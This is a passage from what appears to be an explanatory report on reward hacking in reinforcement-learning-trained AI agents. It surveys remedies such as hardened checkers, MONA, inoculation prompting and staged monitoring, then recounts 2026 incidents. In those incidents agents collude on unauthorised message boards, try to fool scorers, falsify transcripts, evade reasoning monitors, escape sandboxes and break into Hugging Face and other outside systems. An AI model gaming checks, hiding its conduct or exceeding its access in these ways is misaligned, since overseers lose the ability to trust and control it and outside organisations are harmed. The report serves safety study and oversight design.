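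With all the measures in place, the exploit rate averaged over all models and tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 87.7%. Task success hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%), so the agents could do the work without exploits. Used alone, stricter boundaries around grading cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricted file access cut them by 36.9%. The full set worked much better than any one measure because each blocks different exploits.

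Thaman modelled the original environment on public benchmarks that leave test files where agents can read them. Many developers could therefore probably make similar gains with ordinary engineering. But the experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it shows that hardening removes opportunities to cheat without showing that it reduces a model's tendency to cheat.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, catch solutions written to fit the visible tests. For example, they exposed the fake compiler in *SpecBench*. But if their results feed into the reward, the agent can gradually learn what they tend to miss, so a developer needs another set of tests that never affects training.

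Agents can also find new exploits during a training run. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to fix bugs in public software projects. The real fixes were online, where agents could copy them, so the team removed each project's links to GitHub and its record of later changes. Late in training, the agents began reconnecting the projects to GitHub or downloading them again. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so instead of cutting off access, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent what it had blocked.

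The report compares training with and without this blocker. With the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 as the model learned to work on problems for longer. The model trained without it learned to retrieve the real fixes using Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, so its rising score no longer measured debugging skill. The team read attempts from the blocked run and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking, but the report gives no count.

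An agent can easily get around a filter that looks for particular words, for example by assembling the web address from pieces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also reports catching agents retrieving the real fixes, but its response was blunter, disabling Git commands and hiding the project's history. This blocks more routes to the fixes, but it also removes a tool that programmers use to find out when a bug appeared.

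Fixing the checker has the strongest evidence of any remedy, but it would be harder to rely on if training got much stronger, because each fix deals with an exploit that somebody has already thought of or seen. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless checkers improve at the same pace.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

A model often learns something useful before an exploit takes over, so a developer can stop training at the best point. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, and measured its true reward on problems without one. Under plain reinforcement learning, the flawed reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19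 after one pass through the training problems, and was zero after two.

Stopping training at the peak would have preserved a model that solved about half of the problems. But the flawed reward kept rising, so the developer would have needed results on the clean problems to know when to stop. Early stopping also gives up anything the model could have learned later. If a stronger training method led the model to the exploit within the first few steps, there would be little real progress to preserve.

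Another approach is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, as GRPO does. Training then maximises

reward − β × drift

where drift is the KL divergence from the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deng and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At that setting, an exploit that raises the reward by 0.4 is still worth using until it adds 400 units of drift (0.4 ÷ 0.001), so it isn't surprising that the model collapsed anyway. A larger β would hold back the exploit, but it would hold back useful new behaviour too. That trade-off gets worse the more a developer hopes to gain from reinforcement learning.

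### Rewarding each step separately

Some exploits take several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its code passes 95% of the time if the tests are trivial and 60% of the time if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the later reward for passing, so it favours trivial tests.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method that keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. It rewards each step only for its immediate result and for a reviewer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. If an agent writes tests and then code to pass them, the reward for passing doesn't affect how it learns to write tests. If the reviewer gives trivial tests 0.2 and thorough tests 0.8, training favours thorough tests, whether or not the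 code later passes. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but the reviewer has to judge which steps will be useful later.

In DeepMind's experiments, MONA prevented multi-step exploits even when the overseer couldn't detect them. Unlike patching, it doesn't require anyone to know the exploit in advance. However, it doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing tests that only look thorough. It can also make the agent less capable, because a good step earns no credit if the reviewer doesn't see why it helps. For example, a human reviewer might have marked down AlphaGo's 37th move.

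With much stronger training, MONA should still remove the incentive to set up a later reward. Agents would instead have more incentive to exploit flaws in the reviewer's judgement, and using MONA would sacrifice more performance as agents became better at planning than their reviewers. Long tasks add a practical problem, since a person or a substitute model has to judge every step of a 300-turn episode.

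### Filtering the updates

Deng and colleagues' own remedy changes the training updates, each of which moves the model's parameters in some direction. They compared the main direction of change at step 20 with the direction at step 80. In a run without hacking, the similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers of the network.

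In one method, researchers first give the model brief supervised training on clean examples and record the main directions in which this changes the model. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if the recorded direction were east on a map and an update pointed three miles east and four miles north, training would move the model only the three miles east.

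| Training method | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware training, a general method for stabilising updates | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These differences are large, but the method delays hacking and may not prevent it. The versions with five and ten directions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. Judging by the batch sizes, two passes took about 190 steps, so the last column may show results from just before hacking began. The version with one direction stayed free of hacking for at least 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model writing short answers.

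The method's main assumption is that the directions learned from a few clean examples are enough for everything the model should learn. Stronger training would test this assumption, because an agent learning a new skill may need other directions, and each one that developers allow could also let the agent learn an exploit.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports less reward hacking after changing the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt. In a coding environment that allowed hacking, the better of its two versions of this change cut the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Scores on LeetCode programming problems also rose, from 11.5 to 20.1 in the smaller model and from 14.0 to 24.5 in the larger one.

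### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions to ask for the behavior a flawed checker accepts, instead of fixing the checker. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. Their training examples, such as programs that passed a test by hard-coding the expected value, taught a useful skill along with a bad habit. They added an instruction to each prompt asking for that habit, for example to write code that works only on the test provided. They trained the model on these altered examples, then used it with ordinary prompts that lacked the added instruction.

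Even when every training example contained cheating, training with two of the four instructions tested left the model writing more correct programs than before. The model apparently learned from these examples to follow instructions and write proper Python without learning to cheat. The technique also reduced flattery in a mathematics assistant, abuse in replies modelled on Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt wasn't enough by itself.

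One explanation is that training has less to change when the prompt tells the model to cheat. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when told to cheat. Training on examples of cheating with the ordinary prompt has to change the model's default behaviour a lot, while training with the instruction only has to raise the 90% slightly. In four of the five cases tested, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet inoculation still worked, so the explanation is incomplete.

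Small differences in wording can change how well the technique works. Telling the mathematics assistant to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts under the permissive prompt, and developers remove the permission after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that this prevented wider misbehaviour, and Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tested whether it would do the same in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They then tested whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

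Models that learned to hack without the permissive prompt became more misaligned. Models told that hacking counted as aligned behaviour also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested, so developers can't assume the technique will work on every model.

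They also tried to give a model the same belief before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that weren't trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for cheating.

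Telling agents not to reward hack doesn't work well if hacks are still rewarded. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, prompts that discouraged hacking delayed and modestly reduced it, but almost every submission that passed was still a hack.

Inoculation doesn't make faked work any more useful to a customer. It can also speed up hacking during training, so the model gets less practice at the real task. With a much stronger training method, a model might spend nearly the whole run cheating. Inoculation is therefore a poor substitute for repairing the checker, but a reasonable second layer of protection against exploits that the repaired checker misses.

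### Misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculated models can pass standard safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 personal questions with answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the training data's distinctive format.

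The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without an instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when given the training instruction. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so the models were responding partly to the wording, not only its meaning.

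Two more familiar remedies, mixing good data with the bad and training on good data afterward, had the same weakness. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer inside a Python template. Training a model on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template.

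These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may leave fewer triggers because the model learns from its own attempts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When it learned from its own inoculated responses, the training instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's responses. Harmless and opposite instructions led to none. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But in a related experiment, Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from learning from its own answers.

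The size of the problem varies a lot. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) closely followed one of the Qwen3-32B experiments and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721, though it used a single training run and eight questions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unwanted behaviour. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent it.

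If developers inoculate a coding agent by telling it that its only goal is to pass the tests, a customer could trigger cheating by writing something similar without meaning to permit it. Standard safety questions wouldn't reveal the problem, so developers also need to test with prompts that resemble the inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help with choosing these prompts. It found that the strongest triggers produced internal activity close to that produced by the training instruction, and that similarity in internal activity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in text.

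### What developers do after finding an exploit

A developer who finds an exploit during a run can patch the environment and continue training, remove the environment, or return to a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared. Patching takes little work, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned. Returning to an earlier copy removes most of the tendency to use the exploit, but it also discards all legitimate progress since that copy was saved, so a later discovery means losing more progress.

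Developers can also penalise the reward hacking attempts they catch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this may merely push a model towards hacks that are harder to detect. Similarly, penalising suspicious reasoning can lead a model to stop showing it.

In its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misconduct and has continued to expand its alignment training. One of its concerns was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate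 test.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from changes to training, and the newer models always correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, so today's fixes may not keep up with much stronger training.

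### Using agents to find remedies

If training improves quickly, people alone may not be able to develop remedies fast enough. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could do some of this work for ten failures, including reward hacking, deception and flattery. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

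The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five safety benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

The top method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so tuning a model against a single test of reward hacking may not reduce reward hacking elsewhere.

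Chen and colleagues compared the results with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. But only the agents could keep revising their work. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it was probably partly luck.

The agents cheated too, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule.

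*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The danger is greatest where there is no clear way to check the result. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, and their agents may speed up work on familiar exploits. But a much stronger training method would also produce unfamiliar exploits, and nobody can build a benchmark for those until somebody notices them.

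## Deciding whether to train, release and trust an agent

Training remedies reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, so people have to decide what to do with agents that may still do it. A developer decides whether to continue a training run, whether to let its own staff use the resulting model, and whether to sell it. A customer then decides how much the agent may do without asking permission.

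| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | The developer's research and safety managers | Behaviour of saved copies, monitoring alerts, attempts to break out of the test environment | Harm to outsiders who never used the model, and habits that later models may inherit |
| Use the model inside the company | The developer's leadership | Alignment tests and the record from training | Leaks or sabotage of the company's code, research and models |
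| Sell the model | The developer's leadership, within the law | Tests for dangerous abilities and misuse, and the record of internal use | Harm to many customers, and to other people, at once |
| Give the agent authority | The customer | Trials on the customer's own work | Losses to the customer and to anyone the agent deals with |

Training has risks, although it may seem the safest of the four because nobody is using the model yet. An agent learns by acting, and its environment runs on real computers that may be connected to other people's. In 2026, agents in training or under test reached outside systems several times.

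### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers hadn't realised that some of the tasks were impossible.

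According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent that had concluded its task couldn't be done honestly set up an unauthorised message board on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 other agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of more than 500 an hour.

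The agents quickly worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the break-in, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the benchmark's paper and thought the scorer would also check how they got the proof, so they spent the next days trying to fool that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented it. One agent with a larger budget organised much of the effort and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

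The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project on 11 July. One agent found a way in, and within hours, hundreds were taking data from the company's servers and trying to get deeper access. About 700 agents joined, although they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this was their main motive, rather than stealing the answers.

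So the attack was reward hacking on a very large scale. It began when the agents had no honest solution available, the condition that produced the most cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But they did falsify small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

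The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that continued after 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR's account of what the agents did is well supported because the messages survive, but its account of why relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact confidential information, and it set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of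 OpenAI's safeguards. METR also admits that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If some of those agents earned reward with the help of a board, training may have taught later ones to look for one. The incident may therefore have had causes beyond broken tasks and one unusual model, even though an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it might be the last one.

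### Other agents that reached outside systems

According to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models also broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and one of them published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case.

OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that gathered data from the Department of Education in ways nobody had requested, and others that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither agency found that the agents had obtained anything confidential. Transluce reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, tried and failed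 to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI had by then spent two months strengthening its defences.

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general counts 80 incidents in a lawsuit against the company. Hugging Face therefore wasn't the only outsider affected. These figures can't show whether such incidents are becoming more common, because one is a number of organisations and the other a number of incidents, and both depend on how hard somebody looked.

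### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

After the July attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

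According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model with possibly critical hacking abilities, it monitors every use of tools.

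The monitoring works in stages because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 sessions contain a real attack, and a detector that uses little computation catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones. If a slower investigator that uses more computation then dismisses 99% of the false alarms, about ten are left, and people can examine all 20 cases. In OpenAI's system, the first-stage detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators examine its actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

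OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everything works as planned, agents could continue for an hour, which is much better than a week but long enough for the July agents to exchange 500 messages. The shutdown itself is now quick, since a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report in the Chinese technology press.

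The September escape led to another pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days before resuming on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

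Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring during a pilot review. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes.

Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November, it postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted this delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough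 by January. Smaller research runs are continuing, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

These pauses were costly, and OpenAI's pause led to specific fixes. But better containment doesn't make an agent less likely to try to break out. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

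### What a safety case has to show

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write down their argument for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is modelled on safety cases, which aviation and nuclear regulators use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training, but calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

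Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of a run also hold them accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

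Developers should remove exploitable tasks and penalise attempts to hack the environment. They should also set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and stop training if the model exceeds it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also store records of each agent's actions where no agent can alter them.

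A safety case is only as strong as its weakest necessary claim. Apollo Research is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, set out in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation don't make them do it.
- They haven't tried to do it during internal use.
- If they did, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

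The last claim supports the two before it, because clean tests and a clean record of internal use are weak evidence if a model can plan subversion without revealing it. The first claim is hard to establish, because someone has to examine thousands of environments for rewards that favour deception. A developer that has trained on flawed environments, as all the leading ones apparently have, can't assume the claim is true.

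Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI, which loses money and time when a run stops. Independent evaluators have less of a conflict of interest. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

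The terms restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, and the post that sets out these terms argues that the agreements fall short of that. They also cover less than METR wants for investigations of serious incidents. Under METR's proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search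 the training data for similar events. Some investigations would also retrain a model without part of its data to find out what caused the behaviour.

### From internal use to release

After training, a model usually gets wider access inside the company before customers can buy it. OpenAI's employees can let a model use the internet and the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. A sandbox offers much less protection at this stage, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. A model could also influence its successors if employees use it to write training code or score other models' attempts.

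Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

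Similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour for the newer model than for its predecessor, because the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. It might therefore behave worse in ordinary use than its scores suggest. OpenAI accepts that test scores can differ from behaviour in ordinary use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and agents that search for misbehaviour. Yet recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

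Governments can also intervene in a release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order concerned who could use the models, so it offers little guidance on how a government would judge whether an agent was trustworthy.

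### Whether developers should slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development. He thinks capabilities are advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up, but that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do a great deal of good. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments before training and before release, and testing by the government or licensed outsiders. Evaluators would work inside each company. Regulators could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching progress on safeguards.

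The proposal most relevant to reinforcement learning would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. This would interrupt the feedback loop in which better agents speed up AI research. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which suggests it expects the longer wait to be a serious burden.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want common limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposal, which would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each capability threshold. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how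 well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces many of those gains, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss progress that makes agents more capable.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also called on the US government, in a July 2026 letter described by the Washington think tank IFP, to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

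President Trump opposes a slowdown. He told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and wouldn't be "putting on brakes". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry doesn't need a collective slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. On this view, a company can judge its own risks and delay a model when it needs to.

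The July attack is evidence against leaving the decision entirely to each company. Hugging Face bore some of the harm from OpenAI's test and had no say in it. A developer that considers only its own losses will take more risk than other people who could be harmed would accept.

The fear of losing a lead depends on how long the lead is. If time horizons double every four months, a rival that keeps going at that rate will lengthen its agents' horizon by about 27% during a six-week delay and by about 67% during a 90-day one. That is a serious loss to a developer one month ahead and a small one to a developer a year ahead. Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting models from theft. If those controls failed, his argument for domestic limits would be much weaker. (Anthropic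 would also benefit commercially from controls that held back Chinese competitors.)

A slowdown is also useful only if developers can make progress in the extra time. OpenAI spent its 11 days finding and repairing escape routes, so the extra time clearly helped in that case. It's less clear that another two months would solve a problem such as detecting hidden reward-seeking, for which nobody has a proven method. Some critics therefore consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

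### How much authority to give an agent

Once a model is on sale, its customers decide how much it can do alone. The retailer from the earlier example could approve every action its data agent takes, limit the agent to certain actions, or delegate the whole job.

Having an employee approve every action is often impractical. If building the pipeline takes 300 tool calls and the employee spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 75 minutes, which is longer than an hour's review of the finished work. Fifteen seconds may also be too short to understand a difficult command. After approving 200 harmless actions in a row, the employee will probably stop reading them carefully.

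Limited permissions let the employee focus on the actions that matter. The agent could read a copy of the sales records and write to a test table without asking, but have no access to payroll or customers' payment details. It would need approval to replace the live table or send anything outside the company. If only five actions need approval, the employee can spend several minutes on each. The restrictions also limit the damage from a reward hack that nobody notices.

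The software around the agent has to enforce these limits. Instructions alone aren't enough, since Transluce found agents that claimed approval they had never received. The 2026 incidents show that technical limits can also fail against an agent with strong hacking skills, so a customer still needs independent records and a quick way to cut off access.

Full delegation makes sense when mistakes are rare, minor or easy to reverse. An agent that drafts the retailer's weekly sales summary can work alone sooner than one that orders stock, even if both succeed equally often.

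Competition may push customers to delegate to agents anyway. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responds to the proposal that developers avoid the dangers of agents by building AI tools that only advise. He argues that these tools are slower and more expensive than agents, because a person has to read and act on each recommendation. In high-frequency trading, for example, a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to one that didn't.

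Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives information. An adviser trained this way gives better advice, but it has already become an agent internally. The later success of reasoning models and the ToRL experiment, in which a model learned when to run code, both support his argument.

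Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that customers want tasks done, and that a collection of services with bounded jobs, budgets and deadlines could do them without any system that pursues long-term goals of its own. Competition would then favour AI that acts, but not necessarily AI with unlimited authority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI is often bad business, so firms have commercial reasons to keep control. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose using a non-agentic AI to estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and to block the action if the risk is too high.

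These replies weaken Gwern's conclusion more than his premises. Bounded services and AI guards could let firms keep most of the speed of agents without a person approving each step. But a firm still gains by loosening the bounds whenever the savings exceed the losses it expects to pay for, which depend on the law.

### Who answers for the harm

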